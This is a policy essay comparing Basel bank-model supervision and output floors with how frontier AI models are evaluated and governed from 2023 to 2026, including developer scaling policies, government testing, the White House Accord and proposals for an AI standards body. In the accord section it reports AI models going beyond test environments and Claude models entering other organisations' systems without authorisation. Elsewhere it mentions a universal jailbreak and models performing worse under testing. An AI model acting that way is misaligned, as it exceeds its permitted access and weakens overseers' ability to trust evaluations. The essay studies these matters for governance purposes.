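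Losing their role in the rules need not end the models' use. In Maurin (2024), in *Op risk managers say models will survive phase-out of AMA*, managers expected banks to keep them for their own purposes, and supervisors to concentrate on the extra capital they set for individual banks. (AMA is the advanced measurement approach, the old method based on models.)

The Committee restricted loan models more than banks wanted but less than it had first proposed. Banks may still estimate the probability of default for other banks and for companies with yearly revenues above €500 million, but they must use the regulators' values for loss given default, which banks had the least data to estimate. For other companies and for retail loans, banks keep their own estimates, subject to fixed minimums.

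### How the output floor works

The third decision was the output floor, at 72.5%:

*risk-weighted assets = the larger of (a) the bank's figure using its models and (b) 72.5% × the figure using only standardised approaches*

Take a bank with risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standardised approach and €60 billion under its model:

| Rule | Risk-weighted assets | Minimum capital at 8% |
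|---|---|---|
| Model without a floor | €60.0 billion | €4.8 billion |
| Floor of 55% (the EU's level in 2026) | €60.0 billion | €4.8 billion |
| Floor of 65% (the EU's level in 2028) | €65.0 billion | €5.2 billion |
| Floor of 72.5% (the EU's level from 2030) | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |
| Standardised approach | €100.0 billion | €8.0 billion |

The full floor costs this bank €1 billion of capital. It still leaves the model worth €2.2 billion, against €3.2 billion without a floor.

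The floor also changes what a bank gains by understating its risk. If the bank's model produced €50 billion instead of €60 billion, the requirement would remain €5.8 billion, so the bank would gain nothing from the lower figure. A bank whose honest figure is €85 billion can still reduce its requirement by reporting €72.5 billion. The floor therefore removes the incentive only for banks already at the floor, which may include honest banks with safe loans.

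Because the floor applies to the bank's total, it can also leave a low figure in one part of the business unchanged. Suppose half of the €100 billion comes from loans that stay on the standardised approach, and a model cuts the figure for the rest from €50 billion to €25 billion. The total is €75 billion, which is above the floor, although the modelled loans are at 50% of their standardised figure.

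### Simple rules and hidden risk

Some critics thought the Committee should have gone much further. In 2012 Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, gave a speech written with Vasileios Madouros called *The Dog and the Frisbee*. A dog catches a frisbee by following a simple rule of thumb. Haldane argued that regulators should also use simple rules, because a complicated model based on a short record fits the accidents of that record and predicts badly. The first Basel Accord had 30 pages and Basel III had 616. Among about 100 large banks at the end of 2006, the leverage ratio, a plain ratio of equity to assets, predicted which would get into trouble better than the risk-weighted ratio did. Haldane wanted regulators to rely on the leverage ratio more.

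That finding is strong evidence against the risk weights of 2006, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the leverage ratio became the main rule. Regulators in most countries did not then use the ratio to set capital requirements, so few banks had a reason to arrange their business around it. If it became the main rule, banks would have a reason to make riskier loans, because a loan to a speculative builder would require no more capital than a government bond of the same size and would earn more interest.

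A binding output floor has a milder form of the same fault. Suppose the bank in the example can make one of two €100 million loans, both with a standardised weight of 100%, and its model gives the safe one a weight of 30% and the risky one 90%. Without the floor, the safe loan would need €2.4 million of capital and the risky one €7.2 million. When the floor binds, each needs €5.8 million, so the safe loan needs more capital than before and the risky one needs less.

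Models with risk weights did not stop banks from hiding risk either. Before the crisis, according to GlobalCapital, banks packed it into securities with top credit ratings. The Basel Committee has responded by using several measures at once, so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Hernández de Cos used to chair the Committee and now runs the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts it. In *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks* (2026), he defends using several measures but concedes that this adds complexity. The Basel rules now fill about 1,850 pages, and he thinks excessive complexity makes it harder for a bank's board and its supervisor to understand the bank's risks.

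Dropping models alone would not make the rules simple. The new standardised approach for trading needs about twice as many inputs as the one in Basel II. Hernández de Cos asks whether supervisors' judgement could replace some of the detail, but he expects this would make requirements vary more between countries.

### The American proposal of 2026

The United States is going furthest in removing loan models. Its largest banks currently calculate their requirement twice, once with standardised rules and once with their own models. The stricter result applies, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. For the bank in the example, that would be the €100 billion. The American rule has thus worked much like an output floor of 100%, although the two calculations do not cover exactly the same risks.

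US regulators first proposed rules to implement the final part of Basel III in 2023. The proposal would have ended the use of most models for loans and operational risk, and according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2023) it included an output floor. After what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls a significant backlash, the regulators started again.

US banking agencies published the new version of their proposal on 19 March 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) said that the largest banks would use one set of calculations instead of two. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that, for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, this set would use standardised methods for loans instead of the banks' own models. But banks could keep their trading models, and Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that the regulators rejected the output floor for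 them.

The proposal is therefore stricter than the Basel text on loan models, which it prohibits and Basel allows, but looser on trading models, because it drops Basel's limit on how much capital a bank can save by using them. Aschettino and Pippett, two lawyers, estimate in *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* that the package as a whole would lower common equity requirements by about 4.8% for the largest banks. The change is bigger for trading models. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body, found that the regulators had cut the capital increase under the new rules by 59%, according to Bautzer (2026), in *US regulators cut FRTB’s IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*. FRTB is the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, the Committee's name for its new trading rules, and IMA is the internal models approach within them.

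### Europe and Britain adjust

The European Union has applied most of the final Basel III rules since January 2025. That year it postponed the trading rules for a second time, to January 2027, because it did not want its banks to face higher requirements than American banks. In June 2026 it granted temporary relief from the trading rules. The European Commission also planned to start work later that year on permanent changes, to keep competition with the United States fair, according to Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*.

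The outline was still changing in early December. Wilkes (2026) reports in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that the Commission was likely to drop a planned rebate for banks on the standardised approach, which would make models somewhat more attractive by comparison. Dealers wanted a new correlation parameter that would give them credit for diversification across asset types, as banks had requested in 1993.

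The floor is a harder problem for the EU because its banks, unlike American ones, would keep their loan models. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) describes the EU's decisions after the American rejection as difficult. The EU would match the United States if it removed the floor only for trading. If it also removed the floor for loans, only the leverage ratio and the fixed minimums for individual estimates would limit the low risk weights that the ECB had spent five years correcting.

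Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), proposed in July 2025 to start the new rules for trading models in January 2028, a year after the rest of the package, so that it could see what other countries did. The PRA has found it hard to follow the US. Market risk experts in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) say that small differences in the US rules together create a stronger incentive to use models there.

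### Why banks gave up their trading models

UBS and Bank of Montreal, whose home countries already apply the new trading rules, both chose the standardised approach. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that the two banks think regulators could still follow the softer American version.

The rules give banks several reasons to make this choice. A bank has to calculate the standardised figure anyway, so using a model means running a second system. Each desk must keep passing its backtest and its profit-and-loss attribution test, and a desk that fails loses the use of its model, perhaps in a turbulent quarter when capital is hardest to raise. Risk factors without enough real prices need separate capital, which reduces the saving from using a model.

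The floor can remove the saving from a trading model altogether if a bank's loan models already bring its modelled total well below the floor. Suppose the bank with a standardised total of €100 billion and a modelled total of €60 billion has a trading business that accounts for €10 billion of the standardised total and €7 billion of the modelled one. If it gives up the trading model, its modelled total rises to €63 billion, still well below the floor of €72.5 billion. Its requirement does not change, and it no longer has to pay for the model.

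In this example, a bank above the floor would save €240 million of capital. If capital costs seven percentage points more than debt, the saving is worth about €17 million a year, which has to cover data, staff and yearly validation.

This arithmetic also explains why short-term relief changes little. If the model costs €40 million to build, approval takes a year and the relief lasts three, the bank would save about €34 million before the relief ran out, less than it had spent. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the June measures had done little to encourage the use of models in Europe. *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect even permanent reform to bring only a small increase, on a limited number of desks. A bank that has let its modelling team go must hire another,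 and it has seen the rules change often enough to doubt that the next version will last.

### What remains of the common standard

The Basel Committee has no power to stop any of this, though it can respond by grading each country's rules. Two weeks before the American proposal, Hernández de Cos, speaking for the Bank for International Settlements, called for full and consistent implementation of Basel III and warned that a failure to cooperate could lead to a "race to the bottom".

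The output floor is one of the graded parts, and the United States doesn't have one. If assessors rated its absence non-compliant, the United States could normally expect no better than the second-lowest grade overall, despite its stricter treatment of loans. But they might decide that the floor matters little in a country without loan models and grade its absence less harshly.

The EU kept its main exceptions after 2014 despite publicity of this kind. Such publicity seems less likely to sway the United States, because it is changing its rules deliberately and after a long public dispute. Other countries have also changed their plans. In February 2025 Canada's supervisor halted the planned rise in its floor to 72.5%, leaving it at 67.5% until further notice.

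The new rules in all these places still use the Basel text's concepts and most of its formulas, and some of the departures are stricter than it requires. But its role as a minimum has weakened. When the EU and Britain decide how strict to be about trading models, they now look at the American rule as well as the Basel one, and banks in Switzerland and Canada hope their regulators will do the same. Once a large competitor has gone below the agreed minimum, a country that keeps to it puts its banks at a disadvantage, so each cut below the minimum strengthens the case for another.

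## Who evaluates frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

A bank may use its own risk model only under common rules and with a supervisor's permission. In most countries, developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, need no such permission. They decide largely for themselves what to test and which results would be too dangerous. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Every major developer now publishes a framework naming the capabilities that would stop a launch, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). Governments also began setting up national AI institutes in 2023 to test advanced models.

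### How Anthropic tests for biological risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary framework with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

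Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the tests. They included:

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Specialists plan a catastrophic attack with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4 | Biologists' median was 2, and nobody gave a 4 |
| Tabletop exercise | Five biologists, each working with an AI expert, have 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease | Graders could not reliably tell generalists' plans from specialists' |
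| Long virology tasks | Automated scoring from 0 to 1 | 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable |
| Virology questions with images | Automated scoring from 0 to 1 | 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts |

Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, found that this conclusion depended mostly on exercises with people rather than automated tests. Those exercises involve few participants, who can disagree widely. Two chemists thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable expert, while another gave it a 0.

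On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says it is the same model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main biological results. In two new exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

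Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. He also complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed the decision. A bank, by contrast, knows before the year starts that ten exceptions will put its trading model in the red zone. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is fair for a young science, but it leaves the company to decide what counts as enough evidence when it already has a finished model to sell.

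### Who signs off, and what follows

*Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's process, describes the usual sequence, in which staff run the evaluations, colleagues comment on the results, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the decision.

Anthropic may want to proceed partly because other developers' models already create much of the risk, so its own adds little. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must then approve the decision. Anthropic also aims to have independent outsiders review its periodic risk reports, but these reviewers do not decide whether it may release a model.

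The company can also change the thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to cover models that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, since a model could help such a team a great deal without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automating AI research.

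That threshold caused the sharper dispute in November. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. METR, an independent evaluator, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that its model had not reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. Both positions are arguable, because METR's range includes values above and below 2, and the policy requires a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, which is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Under the policy, Anthropic makes the decision.

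Crossing a threshold need not stop a release. For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, and it had already chosen to apply expanded biology safeguards to models it judged to be below the threshold. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including much stronger protection against model theft. Anthropic does not promise to adopt these measures on its own, because it fears that a careful developer would fall behind careless ones. It suggests that third parties should eventually judge developers' safety arguments, and that countries should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

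### What governments can ask for

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release when developers let it. Gadinis reports that the institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 early and found a universal jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards on many kinds of request. It then published the result. The test shows that a public body can find a serious weakness that the developer has not fixed. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that outside evaluators depend on each company's goodwill. Companies grant access one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement.

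The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and also relies on voluntary agreements. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) gave the central decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. The director determines, based on classified tests, whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model".

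Under the order, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. That release may come well before the public one. The order does not cover testing for biological risks, and it rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that an earlier draft had a much longer review window. Officials finished the detailed framework on 1 August but showed it only to selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helped the largest developers, since most smaller and open-source companies had not seen the rules. Secrecy is easier to defend for test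 questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

The US government has also used much stronger powers outside this process. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of doubts about their safeguards. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and that Anthropic switched off the model worldwide in response. The department later lifted the restrictions but can reimpose them. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called the government's demands excessive.

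So the United States can stop a model in practice, but it has no settled procedure for deciding when. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, warns that if a model crossed a dangerous biological threshold, officials would be improvising again, with less understanding of the danger.

### Duties under European and state law

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can demand access to a model, fine its developer and, if necessary, order the model off the EU market. However, developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

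Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Developers still choose what their frameworks contain. Gadinis adds that California registered inspectors in September, but that nobody has written a standard for them to apply.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, she announced that it would create an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The office is meant to assess large developers and publish reports about them, but being part of the department does not give it a bank supervisor's power to approve models.

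### The White House Accord

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI.

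Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Company controls | Monitor the model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent unintended hacking |
| Internal checks | Have an internal team confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
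| Outside auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes any problems |

A bank has rough equivalents of all four of the accord's layers, but it also has a public supervisor above them. None of the accord's layers is a public authority. The outside auditor comes closest, but its reports go to a committee of the company's own board. If the committee ignored an unfavorable report, the accord would give the government no new power to intervene.

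The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he did not name any members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

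Even so, the accord goes beyond testing models for dangerous abilities. It calls for someone other than the people who run the controls to check whether the controls work. Such a check could catch a broken monitoring system before the failure causes harm, if the auditor gets enough access and the company acts on the findings.

### The network of institutes and the US-China dialogue

Governments agreed in May 2024 to launch an international network of AI safety institutes (*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). Its members compare methods and run joint tests. In the first test, in November 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes evaluated the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on general knowledge, multilingual ability and its tendency to invent answers. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In 2025 the network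 tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

Like the Basel Committee's tests with common portfolios, these exercises can show that results differ, but not which result is right. The first exercise also used a model that anyone could download, so it did not test whether a developer would give several governments access to an unreleased model.

In September 2026 the US government announced a separate dialogue with China on AI that includes a way to exchange information about incidents. After the two presidents met in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for joint guardrails, but he gave no details. A dialogue may help one government warn the other, but it gives neither a right to inspect the other's models.

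Neither arrangement can approve or block a model. The IMF grades countries' bank supervisors, but neither arrangement grades how well a country oversees its AI developers. If the British institute judged a model dangerous and the American government did not, no international body could settle the disagreement.

### Proposals for an international body

Researchers had proposed stronger bodies before the network existed. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described four possible institutions. One of them, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set international standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The other three would respectively build scientific consensus, share advanced AI more widely and carry out safety research.

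In October 2023 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of developers and independent evaluators. They argued that there were too few kinds of evaluator, their effort was poorly distributed, and many had the wrong incentives. A consortium could divide the work, but developers would belong to the body that coordinated tests of their own models.

In January 2024, Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, called financial regulators' cooperation remarkable and suggested that other fields could draw on the experience (quoted in Prakash 2024, *AI’s impact and lack of coordinated regulation*). He was arguing for cooperation and did not set out a design for a Basel Committee for AI. His speech that April, *Managing AI in banking* (Hernández de Cos 2024), was about the risks of banks' own use of AI.

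### The plan for a FINRA for AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made the most detailed proposal based on finance. He called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

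Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Independent technical experts would oversee tests for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process was shown to work, participation would be required to deploy a model in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan.

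Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body like this could work but see five unresolved problems:

- **Independence.** Developers would pay the body that judges them, much as bond issuers paid the credit rating agencies before 2008. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry ones, but public members can have conflicts of interest too.
- **National security.** The body would hold secrets about every leading model and become a target for spies. If intelligence agencies gained too much control over it, it might stop serving the public.
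- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments would be reluctant to accept standards from a body funded by American companies.
- **Access and talent.** Developers could limit what the body saw, and they already employ many of the people able to test frontier models.
- **Measurement.** Benchmarks soon become too easy, their uncertainty often goes unreported, and a certificate may be out of date once the developer changes the model.

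They propose that neutral funders should pay for writing the safety standards, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. Developers would also have to commit to both funding and access for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The body would certify a developer's testing and monitoring process instead of a single set of scores. This would suit models that change often, but a sound process can still miss a dangerous ability.

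Gadinis objects to the government's role because he thinks an AI regulator within a federal agency would ultimately answer to the White House. He argues that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, the president can dismiss the head of any federal agency except the Federal Reserve. He prefers the model of international accounting standards, in which a board independent of the companies writes the rules and auditors check compliance. But that board became independent only under government pressure, after the SEC refused to recognise its standards otherwise.

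### What became of the plan

The White House was already considering something similar. Claims Journal reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. It was meant to give developers more certainty after the ad hoc interventions of June, and to give banks more protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks. The reported proposal left open what the regulator would test and who would pay for it.

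Officials circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the draft went no further. In mid-September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he signed the accord, which adopted outside audits but did not create a regulator to enforce them.

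Financial authorities have begun to worry that AI models could endanger banks. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He warned that frontier AI could increase cyber risk and asked governments to support safe and responsible model release as a priority. The FSB (2026) added that it was considering what it could do within its mandate, which gives it no authority over AI developers.

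## Which parts of the bank arrangement would work for AI

Each part of the bank arrangement relies on conditions that banking meets, so giving the FSB authority over AI developers would not be enough to make the arrangement work for AI. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which applies the structure of the Basel rules to frontier AI, warns that the analogy does not always hold. For example, an auditor can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but no accounting rule ties a model's capability to anything an auditor can verify.

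| Part | What it relies on in banking | Position in AI | Main change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Daily trading results and yearly defaults | No catastrophes to count | Repeated trials of narrower abilities and of safeguards |
| Consequences | Capital can rise in small steps, and a formula replaces a rejected model | A halt is nearly all or nothing | Graded safeguards and a strict default |
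| Comparison | Many banks measure one portfolio | Several evaluators can test one model | Equal access and full records of methods |
| Speed | An approved model stays useful for years | Abilities grow within months | Approval of test methods in advance, then frequent retests |
| Authority | Supervisors decide on banks, and international bodies judge supervisors | Few governments have a settled way to block a release | National powers first, and perhaps a limited international one |

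### Measurement without daily outcomes

Supervisors can check a trading model against about 250 results a year, and a loan model against one default rate a year. A threshold for catastrophic ability has no such record, because there has been no series of engineered pandemics to compare with a developer's prediction. Bank supervisors cannot check a bank's estimate of a once-in-a-thousand-years loss either, but they can check its estimate of the loss in an average year.

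Test trials can fill part of the gap. Suppose evaluators make n independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and the safeguards never fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n*

By the statisticians' rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The same rule explains the limit of 0.6% for the 100 large companies that went five years without a default, since 3 ÷ (100 × 5) is 0.6%.

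| Attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Average number of failures if real users make 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Up to 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 1 |

An exercise with people might have 30 participants, far fewer than the 30,000 attempts a computer can make. If 30 novices try to plan an attack with a model's help and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. High reliability is hard to show even with automated tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes 50% or 80% of the time. METR does not publish a figure for 99%, because that would require many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

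The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand attempts with similar wording may amount to only a few separate trials. Once somebody shares a universal jailbreak, the safeguards can fail for everyone who uses it, however rarely they failed in the test. Borrowers who all depend on the same economy cause a similar error in loan models.

Trials can therefore replace a backtest for a narrow claim, such as that the safeguards block a certain type of request, but they cannot show how closely the test matches the catastrophe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. For example, a model can answer questions about biology without being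 able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting with evidence that would clearly justify a pause, such as the results of a randomised trial with non-experts, and working backwards to design practical tests.

In reverse stress testing, banks start from their own failure and look for events that could cause it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contrasts ordinary validation, which checks whether a model is accurate on average, with stress testing, which examines rare and severe conditions. Stress testing is closer to what AI evaluators need, although they cannot list every dangerous scenario in advance. Unlike a loan portfolio, an AI model may also perform worse because it is being tested.

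### Consequences that can rise by degrees

A supervisor that doubts a bank's model can raise the bank's capital requirement by 10% while the bank fixes the model. A developer whose AI model crosses a capability threshold may have to stop a release altogether, so an official with doubtful evidence has to choose between a very expensive intervention and doing nothing.

A single threshold also gives developers a strong reason to distort results close to it. Suppose a halt at a score of 50% would cost a developer €400 million. Lowering a score from 51% to 49% would save the whole amount. If the rules instead required an additional safeguard, costing €100 million, at each of 35%, 45%, 55% and 65%, a two-point reduction would save at most €100 million, and usually nothing.

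For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the steps could be closer monitoring, then identity checks, then access only for approved organisations, and finally no outside access. Anthropic already varies safeguards and access between Fable and Mythos, two versions of one model. A developer that wants to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has far fewer options. Anyone can copy published weights, so the developer cannot tighten its safeguards later.

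Safeguards also protect against a narrower range of dangers than capital does. Capital absorbs a loss whatever its cause, including causes the bank's model missed. A filter for questions about viruses does nothing to stop a cyberattack, and no safeguard pays for the damage after a catastrophe. An official who requires extra safeguards therefore has to know more about the danger than one who requires extra capital.

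The standardised approach would be worth copying as a conservative default. Until a developer has an accepted evaluation, the rules could treat its model as having crossed the threshold and require the corresponding safeguards. Scholefield and colleagues cite Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe instead of making officials prove that it is dangerous. This default would give developers a reason to cooperate with evaluators, much as banks build better models to avoid the standardised requirement.

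Deciding what evidence is enough is difficult. Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so requiring proof would leave every model under the default permanently. The rules would have to accept weaker evidence for a more limited release. The default must also be tolerable for developers, or officials will hesitate to apply it, as they may hesitate to withdraw a weak bank's model.

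Officials also need a way to choose which models fall under the default without relying on developers' tests. Most treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Like a standardised risk weight, training compute is a crude measure, but outsiders can check it because few companies supply the specialised chips needed for training. The proposed limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with systemic risk.

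Compute becomes a worse measure as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, who think regulators might have to revise the compute limit every couple of months. By contrast, the Basel Committee took from 1988 to 2004 to replace its first set of risk weights for loans.

A floor under developers' own results would work much like the output floor. Suppose a national institute runs the same automated test on every new model, and a developer's own score can count as at most five percentage points lower than the institute's. If the institute's test gives 48% and the developer reports 38%, the model counts as 43%, so the developer gains nothing by reporting a score below that. This works only if the institute keeps its questions secret and replaces them regularly. The floor would also penalise a developer whose lower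 result was correct.

### Several evaluators and one model

Giving several evaluators the same AI model is the nearest equivalent of the Basel Committee's common portfolios. European law already allows this, since the developer, the EU's AI Office and independent experts working for the office can each test the model.

Evaluators' results will often disagree. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, list several causes, including the wording of the questions, fine-tuning (further training) and scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). One test's results varied over ten runs even when the questions and format stayed the same. Paskov and colleagues want evaluators to record all these choices and to use software that lets one evaluator easily repeat another's test. The British institute has published such software, called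 Inspect.

If one AI evaluator gets a model to complete a dangerous task and four others fail, the model can do the task, and the four probably did not try hard enough. The highest valid result should therefore count for more than the median, and it would be a mistake to follow the EBA's practice of setting extreme values aside before measuring the spread. Bank supervisors cannot draw the same inference, because when one bank reports twice the risk of its peers, either figure could be wrong.

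High scores still need checking, because a model may have seen the answers during training or exploited a flaw in the scoring. METR searches its results for such cases and has several people review the suspicious ones. A score can also be high by chance. Suppose a model's true score is 47%, and five evaluators measure it with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The highest of the five scores will average about 51%. If a single score above 50% triggered a halt, adding evaluators would cause more false alarms, so a second evaluator should reproduce the result before it counts.

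Sharing software makes disagreements easier to explain, but it can also spread the same weakness to every evaluator. Five institutes that used the same poor prompts could agree on a score that was far too low, just as the large US banks' models failed together in 2007. The institutes should share their records and be able to rerun one another's tests, but each should also try its own methods.

### A year's wait and a tenfold rise

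Bank validation largely assumes that an approved model will produce stable outputs until the next review, as *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes. In AI, the most capable models can change greatly before a review is over. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The increase during a delay is:

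*growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ 3.6)*

| Delay | Comparable procedure | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Proposed review before an AI release | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | Quarterly backtest | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | Joint decision on a bank model in the EU | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | A year-long approval | 10 times |
| 30 months | Northern Rock's approval | About 320 times |

If a model waited a year for approval without further training, its competitors could by then complete tasks ten times as long, and the tests evaluators had designed for it might be too easy for newer models. A developer that obeyed the rules would lose most of the model's commercial value, a loss that developers in countries without such rules would avoid.

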